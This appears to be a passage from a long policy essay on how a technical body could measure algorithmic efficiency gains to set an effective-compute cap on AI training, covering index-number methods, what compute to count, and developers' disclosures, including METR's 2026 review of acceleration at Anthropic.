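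Benchmark indexes also drop tests over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current Intelligence Index and 14 "legacy" tests, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the 2025 edition of a well-known mathematics competition. The legacy list also contains earlier versions of several current tests. Scher's estimates of catch-up progress used a 2025 version of the index, so a score of 45 in those estimates is not equivalent to a score of 45 on the current index.

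Test makers design tests of frontier models to separate the best models of the day, so the tests need replacing as models improve. Under a cap that works, new models stay about as capable as the reference model, so a test that was moderately hard for the reference model should still be moderately hard for its successors. The body could then use the same tests for years, provided nobody leaks the questions.

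The multiplier is harder to estimate for new abilities. A new product has no price in the old year, so economists sometimes estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it. The equivalent for training is the compute that the reference year's methods would have needed to produce the new ability. If that amount is far beyond any training run ever made, the multiplier could be almost any large number.

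Tadepalli avoids the problem by treating efficiency and capability separately in a model of AI research. In the model, efficiency gains produce more work per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains let AI do new tasks. Neither kind of gain can substitute for the other. The parties could make the same division by leaving new abilities out of A and reconsidering K when an important new ability appears.

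The best-known attempt to measure this sort of error in a price index is the Boskin report of 1996, which a panel of economists led by Michael Boskin wrote for the US Senate. The panel concluded that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. More than half of this came from new products and improvements in quality. US law tied Social Security pensions to the index, so the error accumulated, and after ten years pensions would be about 12 per cent higher than with a perfect adjustment.

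Governments have therefore tied very large obligations to an index that experts believed was biased, and the arrangement survived. But the errors in A could be much larger. If a body estimated yearly gains at 3.3-fold when they were 3-fold, its cap would be 2.6 times too low after ten years. If it ignored valuable new abilities, its cap would be too high.

### Multiplying one year's gain by the next

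Statisticians can keep a basket up to date by chaining, which means comparing each year only with the one before and multiplying the results. Diewert explains that chaining brings the Laspeyres and Paasche figures closer together when prices and quantities follow smooth trends. Chaining can fail badly when prices fall and then rise again.

Diewert's example has two products, each costing $1. Shoppers normally buy 10 units of the first and 100 of the second. A shop then halves the price of the first product, and its sales jump to 5,000 units. When the price returns to $1, people still have plenty at home and buy only one unit. Both prices are now back where they started, but the chained Laspeyres index has risen by 87 per cent, an error economists call chain drift. The index weights the price cut by the 10 units bought before the sale and the later price rise by the 5,000 bought during it.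 The chained Paasche index has fallen by 49 per cent, and even the chained Fisher index is 2 per cent too low.

A formula is free of this error if it passes the circularity test, which requires that comparing year 0 with year 2 directly gives the same answer as comparing them by way of year 1. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices all fail this test. Fisher himself thought that only an index with constant weights could pass it perfectly, and he considered constant weights unrealistic.

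Efficiency estimates can drift in a similar way if the tests change from year to year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for mathematics tenfold in the first year, for code in the second and for long documents in the third, and each year the body tests only the task that has just improved. Multiplying its three results gives a 1,000-fold gain and a cap of 10^21 FLOP. But comparing the newest recipe directly with the reference recipe would show a tenfold gain on each task, which gives a cap of 10^23 FLOP.

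Some of the gains that researchers multiply together may be like this. For example, post-training that raises scores on this year's benchmarks may do little for next year's. A forecast that compounds such gains over many years would greatly overestimate progress. But the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against text have kept their value as training runs have grown. A direct comparison of the oldest and newest recipes, like Patel and Han's, shows how much progress has accumulated.

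A technical body can largely avoid chain drift, because K fixes the result that every recipe has to reach. Suppose the reference run needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a given loss, last year's recipe needed 3.3 × 10^23, and this year's needs 1.1 × 10^23. The two yearly gains of 3 multiply to 9, the same gain that a direct comparison would give. This works for any single measure, such as loss on a fixed collection of text, and for a geometric mean over several tests, as long as the tests, required scores and weights stay the same. Small measurement errors still accumulate from year to year.

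### Choosing and changing the reference year

The same series of models can show exponential efficiency gains against one baseline and none against another, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the retraining experiments by Gundlach's team. If a developer trains the same transformer recipe with more compute every year, its multiplier keeps rising when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at 1 when the baseline is the first year's transformer, because the recipe has not changed.

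For a cap, the natural reference year is the one in which the parties choose K, because they judge how capable a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can be by the methods of that time. If they used an earlier reference year but left K at 10^24, the cap would start below the level they had agreed on.

The reference recipe and its tests will eventually need replacing, a step statisticians call rebasing. Joseph Lowe, an early advocate of price indices, proposed in 1823 that governments renew the basket every five years. The body would have to change K at the same time. After three years of 3-fold annual gains, for example, A is 27 and the physical cap is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the third year becomes the new reference year, A returns to 1, so K has to become 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the parties forgot to change K, the cap would jump back to 10^24 FLOP.

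A fixed schedule such as Lowe's would leave less room for argument than rebasing on request. The body might also need to rebase early if someone leaked the test questions, or if a test no longer distinguished recipes that clearly differed on other tests. In the changeover year, it should calculate A with both the old and the new tests. If the two results differed widely, say by more than a factor of 1.5, changing the tests would itself be a substantial change of policy, and the parties ought to decide on it openly.

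Rebasing too often is also a problem, because each new reference year makes past errors permanent. Diewert notes that a fixed-base index avoids chain drift if it passes the time reversal test, but becomes less representative as products change. The body can get some of the benefit of both approaches by storing the original reference run and its test text. Every few years, it would use the newest recipe to train a model that matches the original run directly, then compare the result with the cap it had reached through successive reference years.

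Another solution from statistics is the multilateral index, which compares all the years at once and has no special base year. The Epoch Capabilities Index is similar in that it estimates the scores of old and new models together. New data can change a multilateral index's figures for earlier years, so statistical agencies calculate the index over a moving window of recent periods and link each window to the last. A technical body that used such an index would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer who had obeyed last year's cap might later learn that it should have been lower.

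## Which computation and which improvements should be counted?

To calculate effective compute, E = C × A, the technical body has to decide which operations count toward a model's training compute, C, and which improvements count toward the efficiency multiplier, A. These decisions depend on each other because any computation the body leaves out of C shows up in A as apparent efficiency.

Suppose the reference run took 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and a newer model matches its performance after 3 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining and another 3 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning. If the body counts both stages, A is 1.7 and the cap is 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total. If it counts only pretraining, A is 3.3 and the cap is 3 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining. Both caps are right on the day of the measurement, but under the second one, a developer can later double the reinforcement learning and get a better model without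 coming any closer to the limit.

### Reinforcement learning

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, describes three problems with adding up pretraining and post-training FLOP. A FLOP adds more capability at some stages than at others. Developers also use compute for work that belongs to neither stage. Finally, a deployed model's abilities depend on its tools and how long it runs, as well as on its training.

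OpenAI's o1 illustrates the first problem. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while o1 at its high reasoning setting scored 77 per cent. Part of this gain comes from o1 writing more before it answers. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Compute for reasoning training was then growing about 10-fold every three to five months. At that rate, it would have overtaken pretraining compute within a year.

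In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest ignoring fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, unless it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They calculate from the Chinchilla scaling law that cutting loss by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise, takes about 14.4 per cent more compute. However, if Epoch AI is right in its guess about how much compute o1's reasoning training used, this rule would have excluded all of that training, whose gains don't show up in pretraining loss.

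Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Their proposal for an international agreement is the only one of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that has a separate strict limit on post-training.

### Synthetic data and reward models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. Microsoft used about a quarter of its phi-4 model's pretraining compute budget to generate such data with GPT-4o, though Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter text and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. None of this work adjusts parameters, so it doesn't count on a literal reading of Scher and colleagues' definition.

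In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

It also exempts the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Building a good reward model may require a developer to generate and assess millions of answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a cap had the same exemption, a developer could use a lot of computation to train the reward model and then use less in the training run that counts.

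### Counting the teacher

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". An estimate could count the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the outputs.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 10^23 FLOP, using a teacher model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and has ten times as many parameters. Matching the student with the reference year's methods would take 10^24 FLOP. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training it. Running the teacher on all the student's training text therefore takes 10 × 2/6, or about 3.3, times as much computation as training the student.

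| What the body counts | C (FLOP) | Multiplier A |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 10^23 | 10 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 4.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 |
| The same, plus 1 per cent of the teacher's training (if 100 students share it) | 5.3 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 1.04 × 10^25 | 0.096 |

The student's effective compute is correctly 10^24 FLOP in every row. The result is badly wrong only if the body measures A by one rule and inspectors measure C by another. If A is 10 and C includes the teacher's full compute, the student appears to have 104 times its real effective compute. If A is 0.096 and C includes only the student's training, the cap rises to about 10^25 FLOP, which is a hundred times too high.

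Existing estimates mostly follow the rule in the first row. Epoch AI adds up pretraining and post-training FLOP and leaves out synthetic data and similar work. Aaron Scher took the compute figures for the catch-up estimates from Epoch's database, so the very fast rates he found include the help that newer models got from teacher models whose compute was not counted.

Even if both measurements follow the same rule, the body still has to decide whose methods to base A on. If A is 10, a developer with no teacher and a 3-fold gain can reach only 3 × 10^23 FLOP of effective compute. If A is 3, a developer with a teacher can reach 3.3 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an earlier model cuts the compute needed by up to about 10-fold, and they suggest taking that saving into account when applying thresholds to such models. Under a cap, this could mean a second, lower limit for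 models trained with a teacher. Inspectors would then have to establish which developers had used one.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including on any teacher model. They warn that developers can otherwise exploit a "distillation loophole". For example, DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. They would exempt openly available models and data, since anyone can already use those for free, unless the same developer released them in roughly the previous six months. Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count back at zero.

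Lawmakers, by contrast, have narrowed their rules on distillation. Casper and colleagues noted that the European Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version exempts it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and the amended law dropped that provision. These laws only impose duties on developers, so leaving out a teacher model's compute matters less than it would under a cap.

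Whether a teacher's training compute should count towards the cap depends on when the teacher was trained. If it was trained before the agreement, counting its 10^25 FLOP in full would ban every student that learned from it, however small. It makes more sense to leave that compute out of C and let the gain appear in A. Compute for a new teacher should count towards C, because a developer chooses to use it while the cap is in force.

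### What belongs in "algorithmic progress"?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean everything except better chips that makes training cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides it into five sources. Byrnes reports having no experience training language models and heavily revised the breakdown in February 2026 after criticism. The last column of the table applies this breakdown to a cap stated in FLOP.

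| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate | Does it reduce the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better model designs and optimizers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction | Yes |
| Techniques for handling long texts | Probably very important, but not quantified | Partly; they also add new abilities |
| Fitting the software to the chips | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, or 3-fold some months later, with a ceiling | Mostly no; it saves time and money |
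| Better data, including distillation | Important, but not quantified | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, images and sound, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency | Yes, if the body tests finished models |

Gains from software fitting can easily be counted twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60 per cent of the time, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster is busy only 40 per cent of the time. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60 per cent, the company might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but C already includes the extra operations. Byrnes suspects that such cases partly explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put progress at about 4-fold a year in 2025.

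Number formats raise a similar issue because chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Switching to shorter numbers therefore speeds up training but doesn't lower the count under either rule.

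Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software fitting and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and the data clearly reduce the FLOP needed. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year, while the total cost fell 2.5-fold a year. The split is a guess, but it shows how much a cost-based estimate can overstate A.

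Several readers disputed the figures. One pointed out that the share of chips' peak speed used in large training runs had stayed between 30 and 55 per cent since 2019, which leaves room for less than a 2-fold gain from software. Byrnes, who had originally allowed up to 20-fold, rewrote that part. The same reader listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, including an optimizer said to give about a 2-fold gain by itself. A member of the team replied that their study covered only the years up to 2023. Byrnes then raised the estimate for learning methods, which had been 3- to 5-fold, to 10-fold.

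Byrnes and the reader didn't settle how to classify one example. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, used about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reader cited this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher had learned from about 20 times as much book text. Patel and Han's experiments separated the effects of data and model design by combining them in different ways, but that isn't possible with finished models from different companies.

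Another reader objected that reinforcement learning should count as efficiency. A small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. The practice tasks would also be useless without the training method, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. This objection seems right for a cap, because the body needs to know how many counted FLOP now produce the permitted capability, whatever the source of the saving.

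### Compute at the time of use

A reasoning model's ability depends partly on test-time compute, the computation it performs on each task when someone uses or tests it. Tools also affect what a model can do. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes the same Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to software tools.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much a model's token budget affects its performance. One recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks of about four hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend in progress over the past year looked about 60 per cent steeper with that budget. On a health benchmark, by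 contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, asks whether gains from inference scaling defeat MIRI's caps. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, although the study gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. More tokens can therefore make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, at least on some tests. But scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful.

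*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the levelling-off will last. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped improving at about the largest number of tokens they had written on a task during reinforcement learning. Some newer models seem to keep improving well beyond that length. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and dates it to roughly the past year.

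To measure it, Tillman finds the amount of compute N such that 99 per cent of a developer's training compute went to tasks that each used less than N. The 99 per cent cutoff keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the result. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The "slope" is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 50 to 70 per cent and the model reaches 60, the slope is 0.5.

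If a model stops improving at N, the body can test it with that much compute and see nearly everything it can do. But if the model keeps improving beyond N, a test with any practical amount of compute may understate its ability. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind a model is, because developers don't publish N.

Gains made when a model is used can also feed back into training. A developer can run a model at great length, keep its best answers, and train a new model of the same size to produce them directly. Toby Ord warns that repeating this could keep improving models without larger training runs. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that developers do this. However, he estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index at a given score is falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the method more affordable.

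### Three possible rules

Counting only pretraining is the simplest rule, and it suits comparisons based on loss. However, developers can then shift work into reinforcement learning, as they can under a limit on loss, and also into reward models, teacher models and test-time compute.

Casper and colleagues' rule of counting everything upstream closes most of those routes. Developers would file itemised accounts that auditors could check, much as companies do with their finances. The rule still doesn't count test-time compute. It also favours training data from human experts, which is expensive but uses no FLOP, so Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost. And if several models share a teacher or a research programme, the developer has some freedom in dividing the compute among them. The European Commission avoids part of this problem by exempting exploratory research whose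 only product is what people learn from it, and those lessons then appear in A.

A standard budget for use fixes how much computation a model may use on each task when the body tests it. This makes A well defined for finished models, but its value depends on the budget. Suppose a new recipe needs 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to match the reference model when both may write a million tokens per task, but only 10^23 FLOP when both may write 50 million. A is 3 at the first budget and 10 at the second. A developer could therefore design models whose gains appear mainly at budgets above the official one.

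The unit used to limit spending also matters. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, uses money but allows time or tokens instead. A limit in tokens favours large models, because each of their tokens takes more computation. A limit in money or FLOP avoids that. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that cost more because they take on longer tasks from models that cost more relative to a person doing the same task. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take, so setting the same limit for every task cuts off the longest ones first. The body could instead set each task's budget as a fixed share of what a skilled person would charge for it.

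The body needs both a standard budget and a rule for what counts toward C. It could count all computation that goes into a model after the agreement begins, including reinforcement learning, reward models, synthetic data and any new teacher model. It could then test the finished models at several budgets and use the highest multiplier to set the cap. Using the highest multiplier would be too strict for developers whose models gain little from long reasoning, and models could still improve at budgets larger than the body can test.

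## How much of the estimate depends on data that only developers hold?

The technical body needs figures for C and A under any counting rule, and for most leading models only the developer has them. Outsiders can learn much more about open-weight models than about closed ones.

| Input | Why the estimate needs it | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Main part of C for most models | Usually published, or easy to work out from parameters and tokens | Rarely published; outsiders guess |
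| Compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teachers | The rest of C | Seldom published | Secret |
| Training recipe | Repeating the training at other sizes | Design visible in the released files; the rest often partly described | Secret |
| Training data | Separating better data from better methods | Usually only described; a few projects, such as OLMo, release it | Secret |
| Loss | Comparing base models | Anyone can measure it if the base model is public | OpenAI and Anthropic published curves in late 2026, without the compute |
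| Small experimental runs | Fitting a scaling law | Occasionally published | Secret |
| Failed runs and unreleased models | Finding the best methods already in use | Seldom published | Mostly secret |

Most published estimates of A therefore rely on open-weight models. The 6-fold figure from the Rosetta Stone paper, for example, depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models. A closed developer can estimate A much better, because it has scaling curves for its own old and new methods and can read the multiplier off them. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish this calculation.

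### Estimating a closed model's compute from outside

One way to estimate training compute is to guess the number of parameters and training tokens and multiply their product by six. Outsiders infer the number of parameters from the model's price and speed, since larger models cost more to run. They often assume that the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters. The compute estimate then rises with the square of the parameter count, so guessing twice the true number of parameters makes the estimate four times too high.

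Estimating the compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model also requires knowing how many parameters it uses for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so anyone who knew only the total would overestimate its pretraining compute about tenfold.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose an outsider learns that a developer has 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. The outsider still has to guess how many were used to train the model, what percentage of peak speed they averaged, and how long they ran. If the plausible ranges are half to all of the chips, 30 to 55 per cent of peak speed, and 60 to 120 days, the lowest values give 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 5.7 × 10^26, about seven times as much.

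Outside guesses for the pretraining compute of the base model behind OpenAI's o3 ranged from 8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a fivefold range. Epoch AI grades the figures in its database by confidence. Figures with the top grade could be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, and the most speculative ones by a factor of about 30.

Analysts sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores when they know neither the model's size nor the hardware. That may be reasonable for tracking the industry, but it is useless for estimating the multiplier A. If an analyst assumes that a model with a given score took as much compute as older models with that score, A is 1 by construction.

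An error in C changes A by the same factor in the opposite direction, because A = E / C. Suppose a new model matches the reference run of 10^24 FLOP, and its developer used 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The true multiplier is 3. If outsiders overestimate the compute by a factor of 3, they think the developer used 10^24 FLOP and conclude that methods haven't improved. The cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, and the developer can lawfully train a model with an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

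A constant error in compute figures distorts estimates of yearly efficiency gains less than an error that changes over time. If outsiders overestimate the training compute of all a developer's models by a factor of three, the errors cancel when they compare one year with another. But if their figures are right in 2024 and three times too high in 2026, a true efficiency gain of 3-fold a year looks like 1.7-fold. Analysts who assume that compute keeps growing on trend are likely to make this second kind of error when a developer starts relying more on better methods.

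### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

People may be overestimating the compute behind Anthropic's models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote in early December 2026 that they often do. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less.

One outside guess for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of chips. Extrapolating the long-run trend in frontier training compute gave roughly the same figure. If McCandlish's claim applies to Mythos Preview, the guess was at least ten times too high, and any multiplier calculated from it was at least ten times too low. But the claim is only about most of the models, and Mythos Preview could be an exception, since leaked information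 described it as larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models.

The disclosure also gives only an upper limit on training compute. Models trained with 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP would both fall under it, but if they were equally capable, their multipliers would differ ninefold. The disclosure supports a position Anthropic already held. Since June 2026, the company has argued that the threshold for developers' legal duties should fall to 10^25 FLOP, from the 10^26 in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. I don't think Anthropic's prior position is a reason to disbelieve McCandlish, but a technical body would want the actual figure for each model.

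According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A rule that counted all the compute used to develop the finished model might therefore give a much larger C than the one McCandlish described.

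### Effective compute in the companies' own policies

The leading developers have calculated effective compute for their own purposes. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and suggested tracking it through measures such as test-set loss. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every 2-fold increase.

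If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A 4-fold increase then takes about six months and a 2-fold increase about three. An error in the estimate would make a test somewhat early or late, which is much less serious than making a training run illegal. Neither company published the scaling curves behind its figures, so outsiders couldn't check when a model had crossed the threshold.

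Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the 4-fold trigger but applied it to "risk-relevant domains" and required new tests once six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. OpenAI dropped its multiple in April 2025 and tied testing to the frontier models it planned to release.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

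### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside group, METR, has now examined much of the data that a technical body would need. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

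*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to run the unreleased models.

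Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

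Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

METR could publish very little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not describe them, and these are probably the closest existing equivalent to a developer's own measurement of A.

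Readers can try to work backwards from the published speed-up. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, with 5-fold from compute and 3-fold from methods. At twice the speed, it would grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so compute would still contribute 5-fold and methods would contribute the other 45-fold. After one year at that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

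This reconstruction is very sensitive to the assumed speedup. At 1.3 times the old speed, the same calculation gives a gain from methods of about 7-fold a year, and at 3 times it gives 675-fold. It also assumes that points on the index track the logarithm of effective compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, uses different assumptions in a similar calculation and estimates that methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That would turn a 3-fold yearly gain into a 16-fold to 27-fold one. The redacted figures would presumably narrow the estimate considerably.

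dprkay's Shortform (2026), a forum post, refits METR's graph and finds that a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the scores well. If the jump came from better methods, dprkay argues, Anthropic must have used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7, a weaker model from around the same time. If it came from extra compute, there is less progress in methods to explain. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing each model's training compute, which METR saw but dprkay did not.

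Another missing figure is how much compute developers use for experiments. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its experimental compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If Tadepalli is right, an agreement that limited experiments would slow the growth of A considerably.

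Access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

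METR could also compare the public version of that second risk report with the private one. The public version stated that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A technical body that relied on developers' public summaries would often encounter such rounding, and developers would usually have an interest in rounding A down.

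The trial exposed some weaknesses in the arrangement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Access to the data still left questions open, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

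### Why developers keep the figures secret

Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Developers keep their training recipes secret partly out of commercial self-interest, because a company that has spent heavily on finding a better recipe would like to be the only one using it. The parties to a cap would also have reason to keep recipes secret, because a published recipe would let many more people train capable models with few chips, which makes violations hard to detect. Even if a developer published only the size of its gain, competitors would benefit somewhat from knowing how large a gain is achievable.

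A cap can't preserve that last kind of secrecy, because K is public and anyone can divide it by the new physical cap to recover A. The body could still avoid naming the developer whose methods produced the figure or revealing anything about how those methods work.

### Ways for a technical body to get the data

The cheapest arrangement is to require developers to report the compute, loss and test scores of every training run above some size, including failed runs and unreleased models. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give it to the AI Office on request. Inspectors who monitor chips could check the totals, since a developer that reported 10^25 FLOP while its chips performed 10^26 would have to explain the difference. However, reports of finished runs only show how a developer's methods performed at one size. The body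 would need its own reference runs to find out how the old methods would have performed.

Inspectors working inside the company could learn more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor figures such as the allocation of compute. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment, and that the evaluators are meant to test unreleased models directly, which METR did not do in the autumn.

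To measure A, inspectors would need to run the developer's training code at several sizes and compare the results with the frozen reference recipe. The code and data could stay on the company's machines, and only the multiplier would leave. The inspectors would still learn the recipe, so the agreement would need rules on where they could work afterwards, as well as a legal right of access for them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR never had unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and a developer facing a lower cap would have more reason to refuse than Anthropic did.

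A third arrangement would keep the recipe hidden even from inspectors. The body would write a new test, keep it sealed, and set a compute budget, say 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would train a model within that budget using its best recipe, while inspectors counted the operations. After the developer handed over the finished model, the body would open the test and give it to the model on an isolated computer. If the model matched the full-size reference run, the developer's multiplier would be at least 3. The body could then repeat the process with smaller and smaller budgets until a model fell short. At the rental prices used earlier, each run of this size would cost about $600,000, a trivial amount for a leading developer.

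Every developer wants A to be low, and a company could train the test model with last year's recipe without the result revealing it. The body would need to forbid developers from training anything with a more efficient recipe than the one they submitted, and it could check products against that rule. Suppose a company's test runs imply a multiplier of 2, but it then releases a model that matches the reference run and took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which means its real multiplier is at least 5.

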